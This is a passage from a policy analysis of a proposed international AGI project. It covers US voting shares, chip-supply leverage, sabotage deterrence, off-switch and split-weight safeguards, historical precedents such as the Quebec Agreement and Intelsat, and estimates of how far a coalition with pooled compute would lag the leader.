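However, the draft treaty that accompanies the proposal leaves out the founders' consent and requires only two thirds of the votes. If countries bought the whole 23%, the United States would still need almost 15 more points to reach two thirds, which is nearly everything the other founders hold. But if companies bought it all, those shares would carry no votes, and the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77 points, or 67.5%. It could then make every major decision alone, as it could at the start, before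 anyone had bought any of the 23%. So the other founders would have good reason to insist on the consent rule.

### What the leader would gain

Forethought thinks the largest training run could cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. Founders would invest in proportion to their shares, so the United States would pay $520 billion and the other eight would together pay $150 billion. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Haydn Belfield of the University of Cambridge proposes a similar project and says lenders might charge less if several governments shared the debt.

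A leader that is far ahead may not need its partners' money, since American companies have so far paid for their own data centres. The partners would also receive almost half the profits. If Washington expects AGI to be worth far more than it costs to build, selling 48% of it at cost would give the partners a share worth far more than they paid. Cost-sharing is a better offer to a government that thinks AI will matter about as much as electricity or the internet did. Forethought thinks governments are more likely to take this view, but also that a government that takes it is less likely to create such a project at all.

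Joining a coalition could also help the leader recruit and keep researchers. Foreign researchers might hesitate to help build an AGI that would leave the United States wholly dominant, and the best American researchers might be reluctant to work under strict security for their own government. International oversight could reassure both groups. But Qian's figures on Chinese-origin researchers suggest that the United States can keep foreign talent without giving other governments a vote. The leader will also need fewer researchers if AI comes to do most AI research.

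The United States would find it harder to dismiss an offer of secure chip supply. Members could guarantee it a certain number of chips, put the project first in line during shortages and refuse to supply China. They could also persuade ASML and TSMC to expand production. The United States already gets most of the chips it wants, so it would mainly gain more certainty and faster growth. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* argues more broadly that the United States needs partners because it cannot alone match the scale of China's protected home market and vast production capacity. American allies could provide enough customers outside China to make new factories worth building. The United States would need partners even if its models were far ahead.

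Finally, the United States would largely control the project's monopoly, which would let it "entrench its dominance in AI", in Forethought's words. With nobody close behind, it could pause for a few months at a dangerous stage. A government that feared losing control of AI would value that highly. But the eight other founders are not close competitors, so their promise not to train frontier models removes little competition. China is the main rival, and it would have to stop its own frontier training in return for a minority stake. If China refused, the members could only try to slow it by withholding chips and equipment. The United States would not need other countries' agreement to merge its own companies' projects.

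A joint project would also have drawbacks for the United States. Forethought warns that it would be more bureaucratic than an American one and so could fall behind competitors, and that having more participants could make secrets harder to keep. Forethought counts outside checks on American power as a benefit because they reduce the risk of an AI-enabled dictatorship. Many Americans might agree, but the president who would have to accept those checks might not.

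### What the other states could threaten

If these offers are not enough, the other states could try to make staying out less attractive. Forethought suggests that they could close their markets to American AI products, forbid their citizens to work on American projects, withhold chips and chipmaking equipment, or sell that equipment to China. They could also build a rival AGI, an "Airbus for AGI".

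If the other states closed their markets to American AI, American companies would lose revenue, but those states would also deprive their own businesses of the best AI. A government that wanted AGI mainly for military reasons might also accept the lost sales.

Belfield says a rival project could draw on Dutch and East Asian chip suppliers, British and Canadian researchers, and cheap power from Canada, France and Scandinavia. When he wrote, the European Commission was reportedly considering spending €100 billion on AI research over five to seven years. He thinks such a project might compete with an American one if its members also withheld these resources from the United States, and that withholding them would at least slow the United States in its race with China. But he calls this a second-best option that the allies would much rather avoid. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan rely on American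 protection against China, and he doubts that Britain or France could replace it.

The threat to withhold supplies depends on chokepoints in the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and Germany. Chatham House recommends that middle powers specialise in one part of the supply chain, so that others cannot do without them. As Aarne and Petrie point out, no state has a complete domestic supply chain for frontier chips, so several suppliers acting together could stop the United States from making new ones.

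The United States could retaliate, because the suppliers also depend on other countries. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) notes that Taiwan's factories need foreign equipment, software, materials and customers, and that South Korean memory makers need imported machinery and chemicals. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes that the United States could deny chips to foreign projects it saw as a threat.

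South Korea shows why a supplier might hesitate to join an embargo against the leader. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) argues that the ties that give Seoul influence over Washington and Beijing also expose it to pressure from them. When the United States restricted chip equipment for China, Samsung and SK Hynix relied on temporary American exemptions for their factories there. Seoul used the time to adjust and avoided committing to either side. Joining an embargo against the United States would have meant giving up those exemptions and much else.

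Washington could also divide the suppliers by offering some of them better treatment. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) observes that after the Mythos order of June 2026, exemptions for trusted partners let Washington restore access selectively. An equipment embargo works more slowly than a cut in model access, so the coalition would have to hold together for many months even though any member could regain access by leaving.

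### How long the chokepoints last

A leader threatened with losing its supplies would start replacing its suppliers. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (2025) acknowledges that Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea could delay an AI programme by denying it supplies, but predicts that superpowers would develop domestic supply chains in "a handful of years". According to *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, a restriction hurts at first because chipmakers cannot quickly approve new suppliers or production methods, but over time the targeted country stockpiles, funds domestic research and builds a parallel industry.

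The record suggests that a handful of years is optimistic. Belfield notes that China had tried for decades to build its own supply chain without success. The United States has paid TSMC large subsidies to build factories there, but TSMC plans to keep its most advanced production in Taiwan. By Sytsma's figures, building a chip factory could take all of those years, and the factory would still need lithography machines. But the United States starts from a stronger position than China did, and AI might speed up the engineering.

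The leader also has reasons unrelated to a coalition for replacing its suppliers. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, urges states to make AI chips at home because a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would cut the West off from new ones. Every factory built for that purpose also weakens an ally's later threat to withhold supplies.

How useful an embargo would be depends on when AGI arrives, which nobody knows. Suppose the United States needs five years to replace its foreign suppliers. If AGI is one year away, the country might build it with the chips it already has. If AGI is ten years away, the country will have replaced the suppliers long before then. The threat is strongest if AGI is perhaps two to five years away, because the United States would need new chips in that time and could not yet make them alone.

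If the suppliers made the threat, the leader would work harder to do without them, and they would lose their power sooner. They would therefore do better to trade that power early for something that lasts, such as data centres on their own territory, than to rely on repeating the threat.

### Threats of sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that states can deter one another from seeking dominance through AI by threatening sabotage. If one state came close to building an AI that would let it dominate the rest, rivals could disable its project with cyberattacks or, if those failed, strikes on its data centres. A leader that expected this would have less reason to race alone. In Aarne and Petrie's example, if the leader's chance of winning fell from 80% to 70%, the value of racing would fall from 1.08 to 0.95, below the value of 1 it would get from an equal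 agreement.

Such threats could also start a war. A rival might misjudge how close the leader was and attack too early, or the leader might mistake a limited cyberattack for the start of a larger one and strike back. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* raises the same concern as Katzke and Futerman, that a superpower facing certain defeat would attack while it still could.

Nuclear threats would be even less reliable. Some middle powers have large nuclear arsenals, but *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* calls any red line they could draw "hazy and terminal". The line would be hazy because AI progress has no clear equivalent of an army crossing a border. It would be terminal because a state cannot carry out a nuclear attack in small steps, so the leader could test the line a little at a time and expect the other side to hold back.

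Sabotage is mainly an option for China or Russia. Threats by Britain or Japan to bomb American data centres would not be believable, and an attack would destroy the alliance that protects them. Both countries might still benefit if fear of a Chinese attack made Washington more interested in an agreement. Belfield thinks a project with allies could also signal peaceful intentions better than a purely American one. But such a project might not reassure China if it included all the main chip suppliers and refused to sell China chips.

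### Control from inside the project

Forethought says many of these threats look unlikely today, though they might become more believable if governments thought AGI was near. It adds that the threats may not need to be very credible, because the United States would still control "the vast majority of what happens" if it joined. But terms that are easy for the leader to accept because it keeps so much control also leave it free to do most of what the other members fear.

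With 52% of the votes, the United States could run the project from day to day. It could set the size and timing of training runs alone, because the draft treaty does not list these as major decisions, though it would have to follow a safety policy that needs two thirds of the votes. The treaty does list enforcement as a major decision, so if the United States broke the rules, the other members could not act against it without its votes.

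The arrangement would also be temporary. Members would agree on permanent terms within five years of reaching AGI, or in 2045 if that came sooner. The commitment problem could then recur, because the leader might already have AGI and no longer need the other members.

A leader may have the opposite fear, that the others will outvote it. Aarne and Petrie examine agreements built into AI chips, which would not run any computation that broke the members' rules. If a large majority of members could change the rules, they might combine against one state. They could slow down a type of chip or model used mainly by that state, perhaps to force it to share its technology. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect major states to demand a veto. They think a state might accept the risk if it did not know whether it would be in the minority, but a state clearly ahead knows it is the likely target.

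But a leader could be safe from this with less than 52%. The table shows what different shares would allow if ordinary decisions need half the votes and major ones two thirds.

| Leader's share of votes | Ordinary decisions | Major decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | Others can outvote it | Others can outvote it |
| 40% | Others can outvote it | It can block them |
| 52% | It decides alone | It can block them |
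| 68% | It decides alone | It decides alone |

A leader with 40% of the votes could stop the others from taking its technology, if sharing it counted as a major decision, but could not run the project alone. This might be a fair compromise between states that need each other about equally. A leader far ahead can demand a larger share. Forethought chose 52% because it thinks the likely alternative is American domination.

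The trailing states could also ask for less than a share of control. Aarne and Petrie distinguish two kinds of guarantee a leader might give. Under a sovereignty guarantee, the leader could keep its lead but would promise not to threaten other states' security, for example by undermining their nuclear deterrents. A balance-of-power guarantee would keep it from getting too far ahead, through limits on compute or a duty to share its models. Leaders would greatly prefer a sovereignty guarantee. But if someone later invented a weapon the promise did not cover, the trailing states might by then be too weak to object. Aarne and Petrie suggest that trailing states may therefore press for a balance of power early, while they still have military and economic influence.

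### If the leader breaks away

If the project built AGI and the US government decided to keep it, the members could no longer rely on votes, so Forethought adds physical safeguards. Every founder's leader would have access to off-switches in the project's data centres. The project would also encrypt the model's weights and give each founder a part, so that unlocking them would require the agreement of two thirds of the founders. Half the project's computing power would be outside the United States.

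What the off-switches would do depends on how many founders must act together to use them, which the proposal leaves open. If any founder could use them alone, the United States could shut down the foreign data centres as it left, and one angry member could halt the whole project. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, suggests a safer design, in which American data centres run only while enough foreign states keep sending signed messages. If the eight other founders each had a key and the machines needed three messages, six of those founders would have to stop sending messages to shut the machines down. The United States could not keep the machines running by cutting the cables, because they would also stop if no messages arrived.

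The United States would still control the buildings, and its engineers could try to remove the mechanism. Aarne and Petrie think that protection against physical tampering is harder to verify than software, and that states may have to design it together from scratch. They suggest examining a random one in every 1,000 finished devices to catch tampering during manufacture. If someone had altered 1,000 chips, this check would have about a 63% chance of finding at least one. It would not catch changes made after delivery, so inspectors would also have to visit the data centres.

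Splitting the weights protects a stored model better than a running one. A data centre normally has to decrypt a model to run it, so a host that broke the chips' defences could copy the whole model. Aarne and Petrie warn that one compromised device may be enough. The United States could then run the model in commercial data centres that had no off-switches. Even without the weights, it would probably have the engineers who built the model. If it trained a replacement with only its half of the project's chips, a four-month training run would take about eight months.

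Data centres abroad would let the other members continue without the United States. Six of the eight could unlock the weights and carry on from the same model with the remaining half of the computing power. This is probably their best protection, since it does not depend on stopping the United States. But they would need enough skilled staff to run the project, and they could struggle to expand it if Washington cut off new chips.

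The draft treaty also aims to prevent the AI from being loyal to any one country or person. An AI trained this way might refuse to help a government that had seized it. But whoever held the weights could try to retrain it, and the other members would have to trust that the American contractor had trained it as agreed.

All of this would make breaking away slower and riskier for the United States but would not prevent it. A delay of several months could still matter if the other members used the time to continue the project themselves or to cut off supplies.

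The safeguards could deter the leader from joining, because they would work against it too. Six allies could take the model and leave, or stop sending their messages until the United States gave them more of the profits. Aarne and Petrie describe a similar danger in agreements whose chips need regular approval to keep working, since a few members could hold the system hostage. A government that feared being outvoted would be unlikely to accept foreign control over its computers unless it thought it badly needed the other members.

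### Two looser arrangements

Belfield expects allies in a US-led project to have much less formal power. They and the companies involved would share the costs and receive agreed access to the results, but he thinks Washington would consult them and then make the decisions itself. One of his models is the F-35 fighter programme, in which three tiers of partners got different amounts of technology and different places in the delivery queue, depending partly on what they paid.

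The United States might find this easier to accept than Forethought's voting rules. The allies would protect themselves mainly by threatening to withdraw, so the United States would have to keep most of them reasonably satisfied. That threat would lose its force once the United States had their money and could replace their chip suppliers. Belfield also rates an allied project as less feasible than a private or purely American one.

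Under Bostrom's model, foreign governments, funds and individuals would buy shares in the leader's AI companies, as many already can, and the leader would not have to join anything. He thinks governments could begin at once, because companies and property law already exist. The US government would still regulate the companies but would promise not to nationalise them or force foreign owners to sell. Data centres abroad and off-switches like those described above would back up the promise. So would wealthy and influential Americans who owned shares and would lose money if their government broke property rules.

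Shareholders might have little control. In Bostrom's illustration, anyone in the world could buy class A shares with one vote each, while class C shares, which might go to founders, would carry 1,000 votes each. He would prefer votes to be spread widely and suggests that a single foreign country might own up to about 20% of a company. He argues that even unequal share ownership would be fairer to the world than an American government project, which would exclude about 96% of humanity.

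Letting other countries buy shares in its AI companies would require the leader to give up less than either joint project would, and it could give those countries a large income if AI made the companies rich. It would do less for their security. Bostrom accepts that the US government might still restrict sales of AI abroad. For example, even if a Dutch pension fund owned part of the company that built AGI, the government could forbid the company to sell AGI to the Netherlands. Bostrom also accepts that China would probably continue its own projects even if it owned shares in American companies.

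## How leading states have treated weaker partners and rivals

The United States has had to decide several times whether to share or limit a powerful technology in which it was ahead. It faced this choice with Britain and then the Soviet Union over nuclear weapons, with its allies over communications satellites, and with Britain and Japan over battleships. These four selected cases show how a leading state may act, but not how often it acts that way.

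### How Britain lost its lead and then its partner

In 1941, Britain was ahead in atomic research. A committee of British scientists had worked out how to build a uranium bomb and thought one might be ready by the end of 1943. Britain became the first state to decide to build one, according to the historian Andrew Brown in *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation*. President Roosevelt proposed a joint project, but the British felt they were ahead and showed no enthusiasm. Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, had warned that whoever owned a uranium enrichment plant could dictate terms to the rest of the world, and he did not want Britain to be at the mercy of even a trusted neighbour.

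A year later, the Americans had the Manhattan Project, while Britain lacked the steel and skilled workers for even a pilot plant. Now the Americans were reluctant to let the British in. Britain had led in the science, but the United States had far more industry, which mattered more once the work moved from laboratories to factories. A state that led in AI models but not in compute could overestimate how long its lead would last, as Britain did.

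The United States and Britain agreed to pool their work on the atomic bomb at Quebec in August 1943. The *Quebec Agreement* (Atomic Archive, 1943) barred each country from using the bomb against the other, and required each to get the other's consent before using it against anyone else or sharing information about it with others. A committee of three Americans, two Britons and a Canadian would oversee the work. In return, Britain let the American president decide what commercial benefits Britain would receive after the war. Scientists would exchange research freely, but the two governments would share information on building and running large plants only under separate arrangements for each part of the project.

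Roosevelt and Churchill agreed in 1944 that full collaboration on atomic energy should continue after the war until both countries chose to end it. Roosevelt told nobody in his government about the agreement, and it came to nothing. In November 1945, President Truman signed another promise of "full and effective cooperation". When the British asked for help with reactors to make plutonium, he replied that the promise covered only basic science. The Americans also objected that reactors in Britain would be exposed in a future war and that a new agreement might disrupt the United Nations talks on international control, according to Gordon Arneson's *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, a State Department history written for officials.

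Congress then ended most of the cooperation by law. Senator Brien McMahon's bill had originally allowed some exchange of scientific information. In February 1946, during the debate, news broke of a Soviet spy ring in Canada, and legislators made the bill much stricter. The McMahon Act of August 1946 made sharing restricted nuclear data punishable by death. The administration had still not told Congress that Britain held a veto over the use of the American bomb.

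The Quebec Agreement failed partly because of the commitment problem, since after 1945 the United States had the bomb and needed British scientists much less. The danger the two countries shared had also passed. MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) lists seven alliances between rivals, from the Greek cities that fought Persia to the states that fought ISIS, and observes that such coalitions "only last so long as their threat does". MIRI hopes that fear of superintelligence could unite the United States and China in the same way, but acknowledges that this threat is less clear than a hostile army. Its list also leaves out cases in which rivals faced a shared threat and did not unite.

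Britain still had some bargaining power because it received half of the newly available uranium ore. By 1947, it had more than it could use, while the American programme was running short. Washington therefore reopened talks, and in January 1948 the two countries and Canada reached a new arrangement. The United States got most of the ore and was free of the British veto. The Americans agreed to exchange information with Britain in nine fields, as far as American law allowed. Arneson wrote that, in practice, they shared less than the British wanted.

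The United States returned to negotiations because of the ore, but Britain gave up this advantage in return for cooperation that the United States could interpret narrowly. When Britain asked for complete collaboration after the first Soviet nuclear test in 1949, the Americans already had what they wanted from the 1948 arrangement. The little remaining chance of complete collaboration ended in February 1950, when Klaus Fuchs, a senior physicist in the British programme, was exposed as a Soviet spy.

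### What changed American minds in 1958

Britain had secretly started its own weapons programme in January 1947. Foreign Secretary Ernest Bevin argued that the country could not accept an American monopoly. The table shows how far the other two programmes were behind the United States.

| | United States | Soviet Union | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| First atomic bomb test | July 1945 | August 1949 | October 1952 |
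| First hydrogen bomb test above one megaton | November 1952 | November 1955 | November 1957 |

The Soviet Union tested a weaker thermonuclear device in August 1953, only nine months after the Americans. Britain tested one in May 1957.

Cooperation resumed in July 1958, when the U.S. Congress changed the law and the two governments signed a mutual defence agreement. The law's wording is the best evidence that Britain's own progress mattered. *Public Law 85-479* (1958) allowed the president to share weapon designs only with a country that had made "substantial progress in the development of atomic weapons". The country also had to contribute substantially to mutual defence, and the information had to be necessary to improve its weapons. Britain was the only American ally that met the first condition.

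British progress had brought some smaller benefits before then. In 1956, the US Air Force decided to share some of its targeting plans because British bombers armed with atomic weapons were entering service. The Suez crisis, in which Washington opposed a British and French attempt to regain control of the Suez Canal, interrupted talks about the plans.

However, Britain had tested an atomic bomb more than five years before the law changed, so its progress alone was not enough. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, on 4 October 1957, Americans felt vulnerable to Soviet missiles. Prime Minister Harold Macmillan wrote to President Eisenhower proposing that they pool their efforts. According to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of a Conference With the President* (1957), Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, agreed on 22 October to ask Congress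 to change the law. They announced this three days later in a joint declaration with Macmillan, printed in the British parliamentary record, Hansard (1957). Britain's first test above one megaton came two weeks after the declaration, so it cannot explain the decision.

Dulles told Eisenhower that the allies felt increasingly dependent on nuclear weapons but remote from decisions about them, and that American alliances were becoming precarious. The British wanted a special relationship with the United States, whereas Dulles wanted steps he could extend to other allies. Documents published by ICAAD, a human rights organisation, record Eisenhower's fear that NATO might break up if the United States agreed with the Soviet Union to stop nuclear tests before Congress had changed the law. The New York Times, in a report reprinted in the New Zealand newspaper archive Papers Past, credited the "indirect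 assistance" of Sputnik for the administration's decision to fight for the change.

Sputnik and worries about NATO probably determined when cooperation resumed, but Britain could benefit most because it had its own bomb. In Stafford and Trager's model, a trailing state gains bargaining power by threatening to win the race. Britain's bomb helped it in a different way. Britain was no threat to the United States, but it already had nuclear weapons, so sharing designs with it would not create another nuclear state. A coalition that built a good AI model might benefit in the same way, because the leader would risk less by sharing with it. Congress may also have written the condition with Britain in mind, in which case the wording is weaker evidence of why Congress agreed to share at all.

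The exchange began quickly once the law allowed it. By 19 August 1958, American officials were recommending a first set of weapons information to share, according to the U.S. State Department's *Letter From Acting AEC Chairman to Eisenhower*. But by then Britain had waited almost 12 years after the McMahon Act and had paid for its own programme while its economy was in severe difficulty.

### The offer to the Soviet Union

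In 1946, the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, and it offered to give them up on certain conditions. Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Truman had appointed as a negotiator, presented the plan to the United Nations in June. An international agency would control all dangerous nuclear activities, from mining uranium to separating material for bombs, and the United States would scrap its arsenal once the agency was working. Baruch also wanted to stop the permanent members of the Security Council from vetoing punishment for states that broke the rules.

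The Soviet Union proposed reversing the order of steps in Baruch's plan, so that states would first ban nuclear weapons and destroy existing ones, then work out how to enforce the ban. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory to inspectors and stop its weapons work while the Americans still had bombs. Even after scrapping them, the United States would have known how to build more. Under the Soviet plan, the Americans would have disarmed before they could check whether the Soviet Union was secretly building a bomb.

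The Soviet Union was also only three years from its first test, helped by information from Fuchs and other spies. A state that expects to catch up soon has little reason to let an agency stop it. In Stafford and Trager's main example, the trailing state likewise refuses when it is only one discovery behind. Moscow had other reasons for refusing, including distrust of an organisation in which American allies had most of the votes. Brown writes that Britain would have supported the plan.

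Many Americans also thought their lead was safer than it was. Scientists said there was no secret to the bomb, only technical and industrial obstacles. But publicity about spies strengthened the belief in a secret, and some of the public and Congress thought the country could keep its advantage by guarding it. If the American government believed this, it had less reason to improve its offer.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that researchers tend to treat the Baruch Plan as a warning, though some want to revive the idea of international control. Agreements to limit AI would face the same dispute over which step comes first. The leader might want every data centre inspected before it stopped training, while the trailing states might want it to stop before inspections began.

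### Why the United States shared its satellites

In the early 1960s, the United States had a large technological lead and could have built an international satellite network alone. Congress created a company, COMSAT, to run the system, and it easily raised $200 million from investors. According to Forethought, the United States nevertheless committed itself to an international system before consulting other countries. In August 1964, it formed Intelsat with European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia. The European countries had considered threatening to build a rival system but realised that their technology was not good enough.

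The United States had other reasons to cooperate. The Soviet Union was winning the space race, and a global network would be a quick victory in a field where the Americans were ahead. It would also spread American influence in developing countries, which might resent a system imposed from Washington. Other countries had to build ground stations or let American companies build them, and they shared control of radio frequencies. The government also wanted to prevent a monopoly by the American telephone company AT&T, which planned a network that would mainly have served rich countries.

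The members divided votes by their expected use of the system, which they estimated from telephone traffic. The United States started with 60.1%, partly because the count included long-distance domestic calls, such as those to Hawaii. New members would reduce its share, but never below 50.5%. For fourteen kinds of important decision, the United States needed the agreement of other members holding at least 12.5% of the votes. For some of these, the requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly 8.5%, so if all three supported the Americans, the Europeans could delay such a decision but not block it. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

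Europe accepted these terms partly because they were temporary. Everyone expected the American lead to shrink, strengthening Europe's position. The Americans were willing to give up influence later because the choices they cared about most, such as what type of satellite to use, would come early. The permanent agreements took effect in 1973. They capped the American share at 40%, made it easier for members to set up regional systems, and required COMSAT to hand over management by 1979. The network had reached every inhabited continent in 1969, and Intelsat kept a near-monopoly on international satellite communications for more than a decade.

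Intelsat shows that a leading state far ahead of others may accept partners who cannot threaten it. It is weaker evidence that such a state would share something it saw as decisive for its security, because armed forces kept their own satellite systems. Members were entitled to Intelsat's inventions and technical data, but American export rules made it hard for Intelsat to get information from the military systems.

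### Limits on battleships

The Washington Naval Treaty of February 1922 is the clearest of the four cases of a strong state accepting limits on itself. Britain still had the world's largest navy after the First World War, but it was deep in debt. The United States had the money and shipyards to outbuild everyone and had begun a programme of 16 new battleships and battlecruisers. Japan was also building a large modern fleet.

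When the Washington conference opened in November 1921, Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes offered to scrap 30 American capital ships (the largest type of warship), including many still under construction. He also named British and Japanese ships to be scrapped. The resulting treaty limited the tonnage of capital ships and, with a few exceptions, stopped new construction of them for ten years.

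| Country | Limit on capital ships (tons) | Share of the American limit |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 100% |
| Britain | 525,000 | 100% |
| Japan | 315,000 | 60% |
| France | 175,000 | 33% |
| Italy | 175,000 | 33% |

At the Washington Naval Conference of 1921–22, the United States gave up a naval lead it could have built in return for equality with Britain and a fixed advantage over Japan. Without a deal, it would probably have built less than its shipyards could produce, because Congress was unlikely to pay for the whole programme. What a leading state can achieve without an agreement depends on what its voters will finance as well as what its industry can make. The United States also wanted to end the alliance between Britain and Japan, and achieved this through a separate treaty negotiated at the conference.

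Japan had wanted 70% of the American tonnage, but American codebreakers were reading its diplomatic messages, so Hughes knew it would settle for 60%. The United States and Britain also promised Japan not to build new fortifications on many of their islands in the western Pacific, which made the smaller Japanese fleet safer in its own region. States trailing in AI may similarly accept a lower limit if the leader also restricts how it can use its advantage.

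The treaty greatly reduced competition in battleships but did not limit the number of smaller warships. The navies soon competed in large cruisers, until a 1930 treaty limited those too. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave, and the limits ended in 1936. They had lasted about 15 years, longer than the wartime partnership with Britain but not long enough to prevent the two sides from fighting in the Pacific.

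### How far the cases apply to AI

The United States cooperated when other countries could give it something it could not get by extending its lead. In 1922, it could safely save money on warships only if its rivals stopped building them too. It needed uranium in 1948, a stronger alliance in 1957, and goodwill and permission for ground stations in 1964. Today it needs what Dutch, Japanese and Korean firms supply to the chip industry, so their governments are in a stronger position than the Europeans were in 1964. Forethought makes the same comparison but adds that partners with more bargaining power may take longer to reach a deal.

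A slow negotiation would be a bigger problem for AI. Intelsat's members signed their first agreement two years after Congress created COMSAT, which Forethought considers fast. The US leads China in AI by about seven months. A coalition that spent over a decade proving itself, as Britain did, might finish long after someone had built AGI.

Governments also controlled the earlier technologies more directly than they control AI. The armed forces ran the Manhattan Project and ordered the battleships, whereas private companies own the leading AI models. The satellite case shows that a government may welcome an international project as a way to restrain its own companies. But AT&T had not yet built its satellite network when Congress acted. American AI companies already sell their models around the world, so they would have much more to lose.

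AI would be harder to monitor than battleships, which take years to build and are hard to hide. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) describes nuclear energy as a well-defined set of techniques that need materials found in only some places. AI also needs scarce hardware, but a spy can copy a model's weights. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* cites the philosopher Toby Ord, who expects important AI ideas to leak even from a project with the security of Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first bombs. Leaks would help trailing states catch up, but they could make the leader less willing to admit foreign researchers, as the Fuchs case did.

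AI may differ most from these earlier technologies in how much power the leader could gain. The United States was the only nuclear power for four years but did not gain control of the Soviet Union. Leading in satellites brought prestige and income, and a larger battleship fleet would still have had to cross the Pacific to threaten Japan. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) suggests that if AI progress speeds up enough, the first project to build AGI could become a world government in practice. A leader that expected this would have much more to gain by refusing to share. It would also have less reason to accept a smaller share of the votes later, as the United States did in Intelsat, because its partners would be losing bargaining power.

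## Whether pooled resources would let trailing states keep pace

A coalition of trailing states could try to match the best model in the world, or it could settle for something cheaper. It has four possible aims, each with its own requirements:

- Matching the best model takes about as much compute as the leading company uses for research and training, staff who know its methods, and enough money to repeat the effort for every new generation.
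- Holding a fixed lag takes less compute, but the coalition's compute must grow as fast as the leader's.
- Following quickly by imitation is cheaper still, because the leader has already found out what works. But the coalition must be able to see and use the leader's models in order to copy them.
- Leading in one part of the supply chain takes an industry that the leader cannot easily replace. The coalition may not need a frontier model at all.

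### The case for pooling

In their November 2025 blueprint, Abecassis and colleagues argue that the bridge powers already have much of what a frontier model requires, but that it is scattered across many countries. They think existing and planned computing centres would probably be enough to produce frontier models within a few years. Keeping up after that would probably take far more investment.

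In October 2025, the United States had compute equal to 1,079,000 Nvidia H100 chips, China had 231,000, and the other six members of the G7 together had 79,000. These figures cover only a sample of the world's chips. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the total at 17.1 million, so the proportions are more useful than the counts. The six countries have about 7% as much compute as the United States.

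Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs records that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. That leaves about 18% for everyone else, or about a quarter of the American total. A coalition could not pool all of this, because some is in countries that might not join and some probably belongs to American companies.

Abecassis and colleagues project that the cost of the most expensive training run will rise from $1.1 billion in 2026 to $6.6 billion in 2028, and that of the largest computing cluster from $5.7 billion to $20.6 billion. They think no single bridge power could afford a continuous programme on this scale, but a group could. Members could also share the cost of training data that experts must write or label by hand.

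They report that 87 of the 100 most cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China, and they hope that good salaries and a worthwhile mission would "call home" many of them. But the count includes anyone born elsewhere who now works in California, so it doesn't show how many would move. It also relies on Google Scholar citations, which favour long careers over recent experience of training frontier models.

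The blueprint warns that time to act is running out. A group of states could still afford the training costs, but latecomers would find it harder to get chips and researchers. If AI progress stalled, the coalition's members would still have useful data centres.

### Its figures against spending in 2026

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026). A coalition would not have to match this, because much of the money pays for data centres that serve customers. A better comparison is a single developer such as OpenAI, which has committed about $50 billion to compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. This $50 billion is almost nine times the blueprint's price for the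 year's largest cluster.

The two figures differ so much partly because the blueprint's figure covers the cost of one training run or one cluster, according to its notes, rather than a year's work. Another reason is that OpenAI has millions of users to serve. But Epoch estimates that most of the compute OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs, and a coalition would need to run experiments too.

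Training costs may also be rising faster than the blueprint assumed. It used growth of 2.4 times a year, while Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) gives 3.5. At the higher rate, the cost of the leading training run would grow from the blueprint's $480 million in 2025 to about $21 billion in 2028, three times the blueprint's projection.

European computing capacity is behind schedule. The blueprint projected five "gigafactories", each with more than 100,000 AI chips, by 2027. Brookings reports that the European Commission opened the tender only in July 2026 and that the first sites should start work around mid-2028. The tender offers up to €10 billion of public money, intended to attract at least €20 billion of private investment. Together, these sums are about 5% of what the four American companies planned to spend in 2026 alone.

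The blueprint is probably right that a group of states could pay for one frontier model, but it is much less convincing on what they would have to spend to stay near the frontier.

### From a share of compute to a lag in months

A simple formula turns a shortage of compute into a delay. Suppose the leader's training compute grows by a factor of *g* each year, and the leader now has *r* times as much as the coalition. The leader had the coalition's present amount *L* years ago, where *g*<sup>*L*</sup> = *r*. Therefore:

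lag in years = ln(*r*) / ln(*g*)

Epoch AI finds that the compute used to train frontier models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a range of four- to sixfold. If both sides use equally good methods, a state with a tenth of the leader's compute is about 17 months behind at fivefold growth (ln(10) / ln(5) = 1.43 years), and between 15 and 20 months behind across the range. If pooling raises its compute to a third of the leader's, the lag at fivefold growth falls to about 8 months.

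The lag stays constant only if the coalition's compute grows fivefold a year, as the leader's does. If the coalition starts with a third of the leader's compute but grows only 2.5-fold a year, it will have a twelfth as much as the leader after two years. Its lag will have grown from 8 months to more than 18.

Pooling existing compute would not raise the coalition's share to a third. The other six G7 countries together have 7% of the American total, which would put them almost 20 months behind. Even a coalition with all the compute outside the United States and China would be 10 months behind.

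The six countries would be closer to a single leading company than to a whole leading country. Epoch AI notes that much of the world's AI compute is not used by the top labs. If the best-supplied American lab had a fifth of the country's compute, for example, the six countries would together have 37% as much as that lab and would be less than 8 months behind it. But they would have to put all their compute into a single project. Epoch also thinks the top labs may take a much larger share of the world's compute within a few years.

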